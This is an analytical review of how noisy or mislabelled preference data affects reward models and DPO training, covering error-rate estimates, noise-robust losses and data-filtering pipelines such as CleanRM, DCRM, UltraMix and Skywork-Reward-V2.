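Finally, people may want different things. If 60% of users prefer the brisk reply and 40% the warm one, the 40% haven't made a mistake. *CleanRM* discusses a similar pair, in which one reply offers practical help and the other reassurance. The paper accepts that both are reasonable but assumes a single true preference and treats the opposite choice as noise. That makes sense if the developer has decided which kind of reply the assistant should give. Otherwise, "correcting" the minority's labels removes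 information about what users want.

### How many labels are wrong

Agreement between people gives a first estimate of how many labels are wrong. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, quote 72.6% for agreement among OpenAI's labellers. If two annotators err independently at the same rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Agreement of 72.6% then implies that each is wrong on about 16% of pairs, and 63% implies 25%. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. All these error rates count real differences of opinion as errors.

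Other estimates use models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the ten reward gaps for every pair. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a DPO method that allows for wrong labels, compares UltraFeedback's labels with the preferences of an independent reward model. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, on five public datasets, including SHP, a collection of Reddit posts ranked by votes.

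| Dataset | What conflicted with the label | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Judgement of Anthropic's researchers | About 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Average of ten reward models trained on it | About 25% |
| HH-RLHF | Cleanlab | 39.0% |
| SHP | Cleanlab | 47.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Independent reward model, on 8,000 pairs | 22.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Cleanlab | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | Cleanlab | 3.6% |
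| PKU-SafeRLHF | Cleanlab | 1.4% |

When a reward model conflicts with a label, either could be wrong. A reward model that misjudges 15% of pairs would conflict with 15% of the labels even if every label were correct. If its mistakes were independent of the labelling errors, the 22.9% conflict on UltraFeedback would imply that about 11% of the labels are wrong. If the reward model misjudged 20% of pairs, the estimate would fall to about 5%. The true rate could also be higher than these estimates, because a reward model that shares GPT-4's biases will agree with some of GPT-4's wrong labels.

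The Cleanlab figures for HH-RLHF and SHP are hard to take literally. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice its number of pairs, which suggests they gave each response its own label. But a comparison shows only which of two responses is better. A rejected answer to an easy question may be better than a chosen answer to a hard one, so the labels will look inconsistent across prompts even if every comparison is right. The three datasets with low estimates avoid this problem because they have ratings for individual responses.

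Held-out accuracy is also evidence against the 39% figure. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were random mistakes, even a perfect reward model would match the recorded choice in only 61% of unseen pairs. Bai and colleagues' reward models exceeded 70% on the helpfulness comparisons. With that many errors, they could have done so only if the errors followed a pattern the models could learn.

### The arithmetic of random flips

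Suppose annotators who judged carefully would prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and a random fraction $e$ of the labels then flips. A recorded preference for A is either a true preference for A that survived or a true preference for B that flipped:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.3$, the recorded probability is 0.62. A is still preferred, but its margin over an even split shrinks from 30 percentage points to 12. In general, $p' - 0.5 = (1-2e)(p - 0.5)$, so the preference order stays the same at any flip rate below 50% and reverses above 50%.

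When some labels are flipped, the preferred response's lead shrinks, and the number of labels needed to detect it rises faster than the lead shrinks. If $p$ is the probability that a label favors a given response before flips and $p'$ is the probability after a fraction $e$ of labels are flipped, a one-point change in $p$ moves $p'$ by only $1-2e$ points. For a nearly evenly matched pair, the random variation from label to label stays about the same. At a flip rate of 30%, the effect is 0.4 times as large, so detecting it takes $1/0.4^2$, or 6.25, times as many labels. Each label therefore carries $(1-2e)^2$ as much information as it would without flips, which is 16% at this flip rate.

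| Flip rate | Recorded probability when $p = 0.8$ | Information left per label, evenly matched pair | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 16% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 4% | 25 |
| 45% | 0.53 | 1% | 100 |

Labels on pairs with a clearer preference lose even more information, because clean labels on such pairs vary little and flips add a lot of variation. At $p = 0.8$ and a 30% flip rate, each label keeps about 11% of its information about the reward gap.

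A large dataset can reduce the effect of randomly flipped labels. If the better response should win 80% of the time, the majority of clean labels across 11 similar pairs favours the wrong response about 1% of the time. Flipping 30% of the labels raises that risk to 20%, but with 101 pairs at the same flip rate it falls below 1% again. A topic with only a handful of pairs is therefore much more vulnerable to random errors than the dataset's total size suggests.

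Datasets with the same average flip rate can also differ in how much information their labels keep. If every pair has a 20% flip rate, each label on a nearly even match keeps 36% of its information. If half the pairs have clean labels and the other half have a 40% flip rate, such labels keep 52% on average, but those in the noisy half keep only 4%. If the flip rate on hard prompts exceeds 50%, the reward model will learn the wrong order there, and more labels will make it more confident in that order.

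### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in each of their four datasets and trained reward models on the result. They reported what percentage of its peak held-out accuracy each model kept:

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
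| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

They conclude that all four datasets are "extremely noise invariant". That fits UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena but not HH-RLHF, where Llama 2 kept 78.9% of its peak accuracy. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, which is already 78.9% of a 63.4% peak. If the peak was 70%, the model trained on noisy labels scored about 55% and lost roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

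On HH-RLHF, reward models needed only 10–25% of the pairs to reach 95% of their full accuracy. Flipping 30% of the labels leaves each pair with at most 16% of its information, so models trained on the flipped labels would be expected to keep about 95% too, but none did. Flips apparently do harm beyond the information they remove, perhaps because a model memorises some of the wrong labels. Such memorisation would help explain why the base version of Llama 2 kept less of its accuracy than the two smaller models on every dataset. Llama 2 Chat did much better on HH-RLHF, but its earlier RLHF training had included part of that dataset.

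Shen and colleagues attribute the robustness to shrinking confidence. As they flipped more labels, the probabilities that the reward models assigned to the chosen responses moved towards 0.5, which doesn't affect accuracy as long as they stay above 0.5. The probabilities fell towards 0.5 sooner for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena than for the other datasets. They suggest that HH-RLHF's original labels may already have been noisier.

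Flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback even improved one measure. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on clean labels had been overconfident, and training on noisy labels lowered confidence, so the better calibration doesn't mean that the reward model had learned more about good responses.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (March 2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, on HelpSteer2. The dataset's annotators record the direction and strength of each preference on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. The researchers replaced some of the labels with a level drawn at random. A random level points the wrong way only three times in seven, so replacing half the labels is much milder than flipping half of them. The second column below converts the percentage of labels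 replaced into an approximate flip rate among the labels that aren't ties.

| Labels replaced | Approximate flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 23% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 36% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

At a flip rate of about 36%, the reward model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing on both tests. The decline is gradual, as expected from the arithmetic, but too large to call the model invariant to noise. Scores on individual sections were erratic. The RewardBench reasoning score fell from 80.4 to 61.9 when half the labels were random, then rose to 72.4 when three quarters were random, so small differences between these runs mean little.

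Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels up or down by a single level. Even when they did this to every label, the RewardBench score stayed at 84.6 and the RM-Bench score at 64.7. They call this systematic noise, but the shifts went up and down equally often, and they could turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. The result suggests that annotators can be careless about the strength of a preference if they get its direction right. The experiment didn't test what happens when annotators share a bias.

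### Reversing the labels that models distrust

Wang, Zheng and colleagues used their ten reward models to study which HH-RLHF pairs were harmful. They defined a pair's preference strength as the reward for the response labelled as chosen minus the reward for the rejected one, averaged across the models. A negative strength therefore means that the rejected response scored higher on average. In one nearly tied pair, with a strength of 0.0027, a user asked for help with a running routine and both replies only asked what kind the user wanted.

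The researchers sorted the pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs did worse than guessing on validation data. Those trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing, and those trained on the rest learned useful preferences. When the researchers reversed the labels of the weakest 20% and retrained, those pairs improved accuracy. Skywork-Reward-V2 later corrected suspect pairs on a much larger scale.

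Part of this result follows from how the groups were chosen. The weakest pairs contradict the pattern in the rest of the dataset. A model trained only on them will learn the opposite pattern and do badly on any validation set that follows the majority, whether the labels are mistakes or a minority's honest preferences. In ordinary training, these pairs make up only a fifth of the data, so their effect would be smaller.

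The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence that many of the labels were wrong. GPT-4's choice matched the recorded one in only 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest strength, compared with 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. GPT-4 has its own biases, but it had not learned its preferences from these labels.

The clearest preferences weren't the best training data either. When a reward model was trained only on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, its training loss quickly fell towards zero while its validation loss rose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues think the model had learned surface patterns that separated these easy pairs, and they found that making the labels less certain helped.

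### Losses that allow for errors

Label smoothing is the simplest way to make labels less certain. Write $z$ for the reward gap in favour of the recorded choice and $L(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ for the ordinary loss. Smoothing treats every label as if it had a small probability $\alpha$ of being wrong:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}(z) = (1-\alpha)\,L(z) + \alpha\,L(-z) = L(z) + \alpha z$$

The second form follows from $L(-z) = L(z) + z$ and shows that smoothing adds a small penalty that grows with the gap. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss on a pair is lowest when the model is 90% confident, at a gap of 2.20, and rises again at wider gaps. DPO with this smoothing is called conservative DPO, or cDPO.

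A noise-corrected loss does nearly the reverse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO, called robust DPO, in which the developer supplies the flip rate $e$:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(z) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(z) - e\,L(-z)}{1-2e} = L(z) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,z$$

Suppose a large dataset contains many copies of one pair, with a fraction $e$ of the labels flipped. The correctly labelled copies, a fraction $1-e$, contribute $L_{\text{robust}}(z)$, and the flipped copies contribute $L_{\text{robust}}(-z)$. In the average, the terms in $L(-z)$ cancel and leave $L(z)$, the loss on the true label. With no flips, the formula reduces to ordinary DPO. At a flip rate of 50%, the denominator is zero because the labels contain no information about the true preference.

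The two losses have different purposes. In the earlier example, random flips shrink the learned preference from 0.80 to 0.62. Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ would shrink it further, to about 0.60, because on average it acts like flipping another 10% of the labels. The extra shrinkage can stop a model from becoming overconfident on a small dataset. Robust DPO with the correct flip rate would instead restore the preference to 0.80.

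The correction magnifies the random variation between pairs. At $e = 0.3$, for example, it multiplies the loss on the recorded label by 1.75 and subtracts 0.75 times the loss on the opposite label. The corrected loss also has no lower limit as $z$ grows, so a model that can memorise individual pairs can keep lowering it by widening the gap on every pair, including those with wrong labels. In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF data with up to 30% of labels flipped, *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that cDPO and robust DPO slowed the decline in performance but still got noticeably worse at the higher flip rates. The paper proposes a competing method, so a neutral comparison would be more convincing.

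Both losses use one error rate for the whole dataset. Newer methods try to estimate which pairs are wrong, with mixed success. *PLC-DPO* assigned an average flip probability of 0.47 to pairs whose labels the experimenters had flipped and 0.20 to the others. Because only a fifth of the labels were flipped, the untouched pairs still accounted for about 62% of the total flip probability. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which tested a rival method, found that the corrections PLC-DPO applied fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance.

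### Using a few trusted labels

Developers generally need outside information to estimate the error rate of noisy labels. If 62% of labels favour one kind of reply, annotators may really be split 62 to 38, or they may be split 80 to 20 with 30% of the labels flipped.

In *CleanRM*, published in October 2026, Pan and colleagues get it from a small set of trusted labels. They work with single responses labelled 1 for good or 0 for bad. For each response $x$, a small network estimates the probability $\mu(x)$ that a good response has the label 0 and the probability $\nu(x)$ that a bad one has the label 1. These estimates convert the recorded label $r$ into a corrected value:

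$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \nu(x)}{1 - \mu(x) - \nu(x)}$$

If both error probabilities are 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes 1.75 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.75. A good response gets 1.75 in 70% of cases and −0.75 in the other 30%, so its average is exactly 1.

The researchers train the network by comparing the corrected labels with the trusted ones using optimal transport, a method that matches two collections of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. The distance between two responses is larger if their texts differ in meaning or their labels disagree. Training adjusts the network's error estimates until the corrected dataset resembles the trusted one. The researchers then train a reward model on the noisy labels with a corrected loss like that of robust DPO, but with separate error rates for each response.

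The researchers kept 5% of the original training labels as the trusted set and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied by response. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means that the model did worse than always predicting the average label.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | One error rate for all labels | TrainRef | CleanRM |
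|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

CleanRM's gains are modest over TrainRef, an earlier method that is the fairest comparison because it also uses the trusted labels. Using individual error rates instead of a single rate made a larger difference. This supports the view that where the errors occur matters, although the researchers had designed the noise to vary in this way. On UltraFeedback, most of the benefit came from about 60% of the trusted set, or 3% of the training data. For a dataset of 60,000 labels, that would mean carefully checking about 1,800.

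It isn't clear how well this would work on real preference pairs, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work. Their trusted labels were the datasets' original labels, which may contain errors. A developer who collects trusted labels also has to decide whose judgement to trust, so the method can't settle disagreements between users.

### From the labels to the trained policy

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how preference noise affected finished models in two tasks. At noise rates below 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Flipped labels should produce this kind of acceleration, because going from 10% to 20% noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.8, while going from 30% to 40% multiplies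 it by 4. Training still helped at 45% noise, but completely random preferences made the model worse.

The three types of noise in that study did similar harm when they occurred at the same rate, and the paper concludes that the rate matters more than the type. A shared bias may be an exception, because its errors don't cancel out.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives more recent figures for DPO. A reward model compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a score of 50 means equally good. Ordinary DPO scored 45.9 with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5 with 30% flipped. The paper's own method scored 53.4 and 55.1. Correcting the flipped labels can't fully explain these higher scores, since perfect correction would only restore the original labels and a score of about 50. The method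 may also have reduced the effect of errors already in UltraFeedback, or its answers may have suited the reward model. Running the method on the original labels would help separate the effect of correcting flipped labels from other advantages.

*CleanRM* used its corrected reward model to train policies with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. On HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, Qwen3 8B scored 0.665 after training with the uncorrected reward model and 0.794 with CleanRM. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.522 and 0.696, respectively. An earlier method by Pan and colleagues, designed to leave suspect labels out of training, raised $R^2$ on the same safety dataset by a similar amount, from 0.642 to 0.772, but their two policies' HarmBench scores rose by less than 0.02. The papers used different policies and noise, but the contrast shows that a better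 fit to test labels poorly predicts the benefit to a policy. Neither paper compares these policies with ones trained on the original labels, so they don't show how much of the damage the corrections repaired.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found a more extreme gap with simulated robots. One reward model, trained on error-free preference labels, ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly. The policy trained on that reward model reached its target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. It had learned to spin the robot's arm very fast, because speed was correlated with success in the training data.

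The researchers then added several kinds of noise, including randomly reversing 10% of the preferences. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies' performance fell sharply. Reward models trained with noise were closer to the true reward than those trained without it in situations the training data covered, but further from it in situations the policies reached during reinforcement learning. Language models are less vulnerable to this failure because they start from a capable SFT model and a KL penalty keeps them near it. But the test pairs for a language reward model also come from the training distribution, so they don't measure how accurately it scores responses outside that distribution.

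Smaller reward gaps can weaken a policy even when the reward model ranks every response correctly. Flipping 30% of labels reduces a reward gap of 1.39 to 0.49. The exact solution to the PPO objective depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so for that pair the smaller gap has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.28, and the policy moves less towards the better response. A developer can compensate by lowering $\beta$, but that also magnifies the reward model's mistakes, which haven't shrunk along with the useful gaps. Best-of-N avoids the problem if the ranking is still correct, since it ignores the size of the gap.

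Held-out accuracy is least reliable when the test labels share the bias of the training labels. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, a reward model that always prefers the longer one scores 70% on those pairs, while a model without the bias scores 50%. A developer who picks the higher-scoring reward model will train the policy to write longer answers.

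## Whether filtering beats keeping every pair

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can remove those pairs instead of correcting the loss for label errors. In the experiments below, removing pairs whose ranking a reward model's scores contradicted usually raised a DPO-trained model's average score by about a point. The larger gains came from pipelines that also changed which tasks the data covered or had people check the labels. Filters have also removed pairs that were needed for training.

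### What DPO takes from a pair

A model can still learn very little from a correctly labelled pair. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derived the optimal policy under DPO when the chosen and rejected responses come from two known distributions. Here $p_c(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is drawn as the chosen response to prompt $x$, $p_r(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it is drawn as the rejected one, and the two draws are assumed to be independent.

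Take any two responses $a$ and $b$. The data contains "a beats b" at a rate of $p_c(a)\,p_r(b)$ and "b beats a" at a rate of $p_c(b)\,p_r(a)$. The loss is lowest when the implied reward gap equals the logarithm of the ratio between these rates, so each response's implied reward is $\log(p_c/p_r)$, up to a constant. Substituting this into the exact solution of the PPO objective gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

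Training favours whatever is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses matter most. If the chosen responses never include good answers, DPO gets no direct signal to produce them. Making the rejected responses worse changes little if it only affects kinds of text that rarely appear in the chosen ones.

However, the formula gives chosen and rejected responses equal weight, since doubling $p_c$ for a response has the same effect as halving $p_r$. The claim that chosen responses matter more depends on what real datasets look like, so it needs to be tested with experiments.

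Pan, Cai and colleagues started from the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model and collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked each set of five. They then built datasets that used the same prompts but paired the responses differently, trained the model on each dataset with DPO, and averaged the results of three runs. They also fine-tuned the model on the highest-ranked responses alone.

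| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
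| Best / medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Best, with no rejected response | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while changing the rejected response shifted the score by at most 2.9 points.

A better chosen response also widens the reward gap between it and the rejected response, so the researchers separated these effects in another experiment. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 when the chosen responses stayed the same. The changes in reward differed in size, but better chosen responses still had the larger effect per point of reward. Each point added to the chosen response's reward raised the benchmark score by 2.3 to 4.0 points, compared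 with 0.3 to 0.9 for each point added to the gap.

In the last row of the table, plain fine-tuning on the best responses nearly matched DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers offer an explanation for a related case, in which the rejected responses come from the policy as it trains. With a small $\beta$, the DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one by about equal amounts. The lowering term averages to zero over the policy's own responses, because probabilities must add up to 1. This leaves plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a small penalty for moving away from the reference model.

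On the other tests, rejected responses were more useful. DPO on the best and worst responses beat fine-tuning on the best alone by 5.1 points on TruthfulQA, 3.3 on IFEval and 3.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The source of the rejected responses also mattered. When on-policy responses made up 10% of the mixture, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger gain than any from changing the quality of the rejected responses. The same substitution added only 1.9 points when the chosen responses were poor. Filtering pairs only by the chosen response's score would not account for this effect.

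### Differences that teach nothing

Two sorting programs that differ in a single line, where one drops the last item, make a very informative pair. If they also differ in layout, variable names and comments, the model can learn any of those differences instead. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a score for how much of the difference between two responses is useful:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

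Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward gap, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. If two programs have a reward gap of 2 and a total distance of 99, the score is 0.0038. Rewriting one program to increase the distance to 399 cuts the score to a quarter of that.

The researchers tested the idea on the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from different models. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores, which adjust for the judge's preference for long answers.

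| Source of the two responses | How the label was assigned | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| The model being trained | Reward model | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reward model | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Reward model | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Reward model | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Gemma always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

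The last two rows use the same responses and differ only in the direction of the labels on about 30% of the pairs, those where the reward model preferred Mistral's answer. That difference in labels changed the score by almost 10 points on Llama 3.2 but only slightly on Llama 2. Labelling by a model's reputation is therefore risky, although the damage varies.

The comparison between single-source and mixed pairs is less well controlled. When both responses came from one model, Huang and Goyal picked the best and worst of five samples, but the mixed pairs had only one sample from each model. The single-source datasets may have done better because their chosen responses were better, as Pan, Cai and colleagues would predict.

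Across many such datasets, the average DCRM score correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. DCRM is still a rough guide, since it leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Huang and Goyal also used it to choose pairs from an existing pool of responses, and report better results than from choosing the widest reward gap. For Llama 3.2's own samples, choosing by DCRM reduced the average edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens and lowered the reward gap by only 15%.

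*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao et al., 2025) found a similar problem with extreme pairs. Developers often sample many responses and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Policies trained on these pairs got worse as the number of samples grew. Choosing a rejected response about two standard deviations below the average reward avoided the decline. If rewards follow a bell curve, the worst of 30 samples would fall roughly there. With hundreds of samples, the worst response may be broken or off-topic, and a model learns little from rejecting something it would almost never write. The top-scoring response is also more likely to be one that the reward model overrated.

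### Weak responses can still teach

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng et al., 2025) found that a strong model can learn from pairs of weak responses, which suggests that the chosen response doesn't set a ceiling on what DPO can teach. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The trained model matched Tülu 3, which started from the same model but learned from much stronger ones, including GPT-4o.

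The formula of Pan, Cai and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose an SFT model gives complete answers 70% of the time. Only 40% of the chosen responses in a dataset are complete, but only 20% of the rejected ones are. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the weight of complete answers by $0.4/0.2 = 2$ and that of incomplete answers by $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. The share of complete answers rises to

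$$\frac{0.7 \times 2}{0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 0.75} = 86\%$$

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone would pull the model down towards 40%. DPO can exceed their quality because it learns from the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected responses.

Pan, Cai and colleagues write that it would be unreasonable to expect a model much better than its chosen responses, which conflicts with both this calculation and the result of Geng and colleagues. But in Pan and Cai's own table, pairing low with worst responses doubled the SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score. Weak pairs can also hurt performance, as on the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, where the same kind of pairing lowered IFEval from 74.3 to 66.5.

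Results also conflict on how much the chosen response matters across weak and strong pairs. Ivison and colleagues got slightly worse results from UltraFeedback pairs written by its strongest models than from those written by its middle group. They grouped pairs by the average quality of the models, while Pan, Cai and colleagues ranked responses to the same prompt. A strong model's pairs may contain two similarly good answers, which would weaken the contrast even as the chosen response improves.

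When two pairs for the same prompt are both correctly ordered, the one with the better chosen response is usually the better choice. But an absolute quality threshold could discard many pairs whose responses are weak but still correctly ordered.

### UltraMix: filtering five datasets

Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix from the five DPO datasets they had compared at full size. Using their existing prompt ratings and reward-model scores for those datasets, they filtered and combined the pairs in stages:

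1. They kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt that wasn't very easy, and removed the disputed ones, in which the rejected response scored at least as high as the chosen one (20–30% of pairs in four of the datasets).
2. Within each dataset, they removed the quarter of the remaining pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. For Code-Preference-Pairs, they kept only the top fifth so that code wouldn't dominate.
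3. Where several pairs shared a prompt, they kept the one whose chosen response scored highest. This left about 170,000 pairs.
4. They added back 17,000 pairs, which they describe as mathematics and code, to make a version with 187,000.
5. They added 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with high-scoring responses but only average prompts, for a final total of about 190,000.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the 170,000-pair version produced by the early filters scored 54.16 on average, barely above the 53.96 of the full Tülu 3 mix. It gained 4.7 points on TruthfulQA, but it lost 1.6 on the coding test HumanEval, 1.4 on MATH and 1.0 on IFEval because the filters had removed pairs needed for those tasks.

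The final version scored 56.04 with 30% fewer pairs than the Tülu 3 mix. Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 59.56 to 62.05, and six other models gained between 1.1 and 1.9 points. It is encouraging that one recipe worked on eight models. But the researchers added pairs after seeing where the first version had done worse, then tested the new versions on the same benchmarks, so some of the improvement may be specific to those tests.

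It isn't clear which of the added pairs helped. Going from 187,000 to 190,000 pairs raised Llama's score by 0.7, which the paper credits to the 3,000 new pairs. But the shares it lists for each source imply that the number of UltraFeedback pairs fell by about 9,000 while the number from the Tülu 3 mix rose by about 12,000. The paper's two breakdowns of the final mixture by task also differ, with requests for information making up 32.7% in one and 38.7% in the other.

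Partial versions of the recipe help separate the filters:

| Training data | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 mix, complete | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Tülu 3 mix, disputed pairs removed | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix recipe, only disputed pairs removed | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| UltraMix recipe, only poor prompts removed | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix recipe, disputed pairs left in | 52.86 | 58.79 |
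| UltraMix, final version | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Removing disputed pairs from the Tülu 3 mix alone added about a point on both models. It also helped on each of the other four datasets, and the average gain over all ten comparisons was 0.9 points. Each comparison is a single run, but gains in all ten are unlikely to be luck. Having fewer pairs probably doesn't explain the gains either, since random cuts slightly lowered the average scores of Ivison and colleagues' models.

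Yet when the same filter was used alone in the UltraMix recipe, Llama scored more than 3 points lower than it did with the filtered Tülu 3 mix. About four fifths of the shortfall relative to the complete Tülu 3 mix was in mathematics and code, even though the five datasets include some 55,000 extra code pairs. Pairs from the other four datasets may have diluted the useful Tülu 3 pairs until later steps removed most of those additions. Tülu 3 supplies 81% of the pairs in the final mixture, so UltraMix is closer to an edited version of that dataset than to an even blend of five.

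Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the filters work only in combination. The experiment has no baseline trained on all five datasets without filtering, so we can't tell whether filtering repaired the pool or mostly limited the damage from adding four weaker datasets to a strong one.

### Removing pairs with small gaps

Another common filter keeps only pairs with a large reward gap. Djuhera and colleagues compared keeping the 40% of HelpSteer3 pairs with the largest gaps to removing only the disputed pairs. The paper's averages don't match its two listed leaderboard scores, but recalculating them from those scores gives the same ranking. The gap filter lowered Llama's average by about 0.9 points and Qwen's by 0.6. Removing disputed pairs raised Llama's average by about 0.5 points and Qwen's by 0.3.

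This fits the finding that the gap matters less than the chosen response, but the gap filter also left far fewer pairs to train on. Training on a random 40% of HelpSteer3 might have given equally bad results. The paper's similar test on the larger pool is harder to use because some of the Qwen columns may contain the wrong results. The gap filter's results there are within 0.03 points of those for the unfiltered Tülu 3 mix on all 14 benchmarks, and the results for the gap filter combined with a prompt filter are identical to those for the 170,000-pair UltraMix.

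### Skywork-Reward-V2: people first, then machines

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) curated data for reward models on a much larger scale, keeping 26 million of the 40 million public preference pairs they gathered. Their pipeline began with human judgement, which guided the automatic steps.

The researchers started from an existing set of about 80,000 pairs. For each pair, a language model suggested the task type, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators then judged some of the pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. The researchers call these human-checked pairs "gold" and those labelled by language models "silver".

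The researchers trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. They then searched for unlabelled pairs similar to the gold ones, retrieving more for those the model ranked poorly. If the model gave the correct order a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. Above 0.5, they retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 led to four new pairs and 0.9 to one. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

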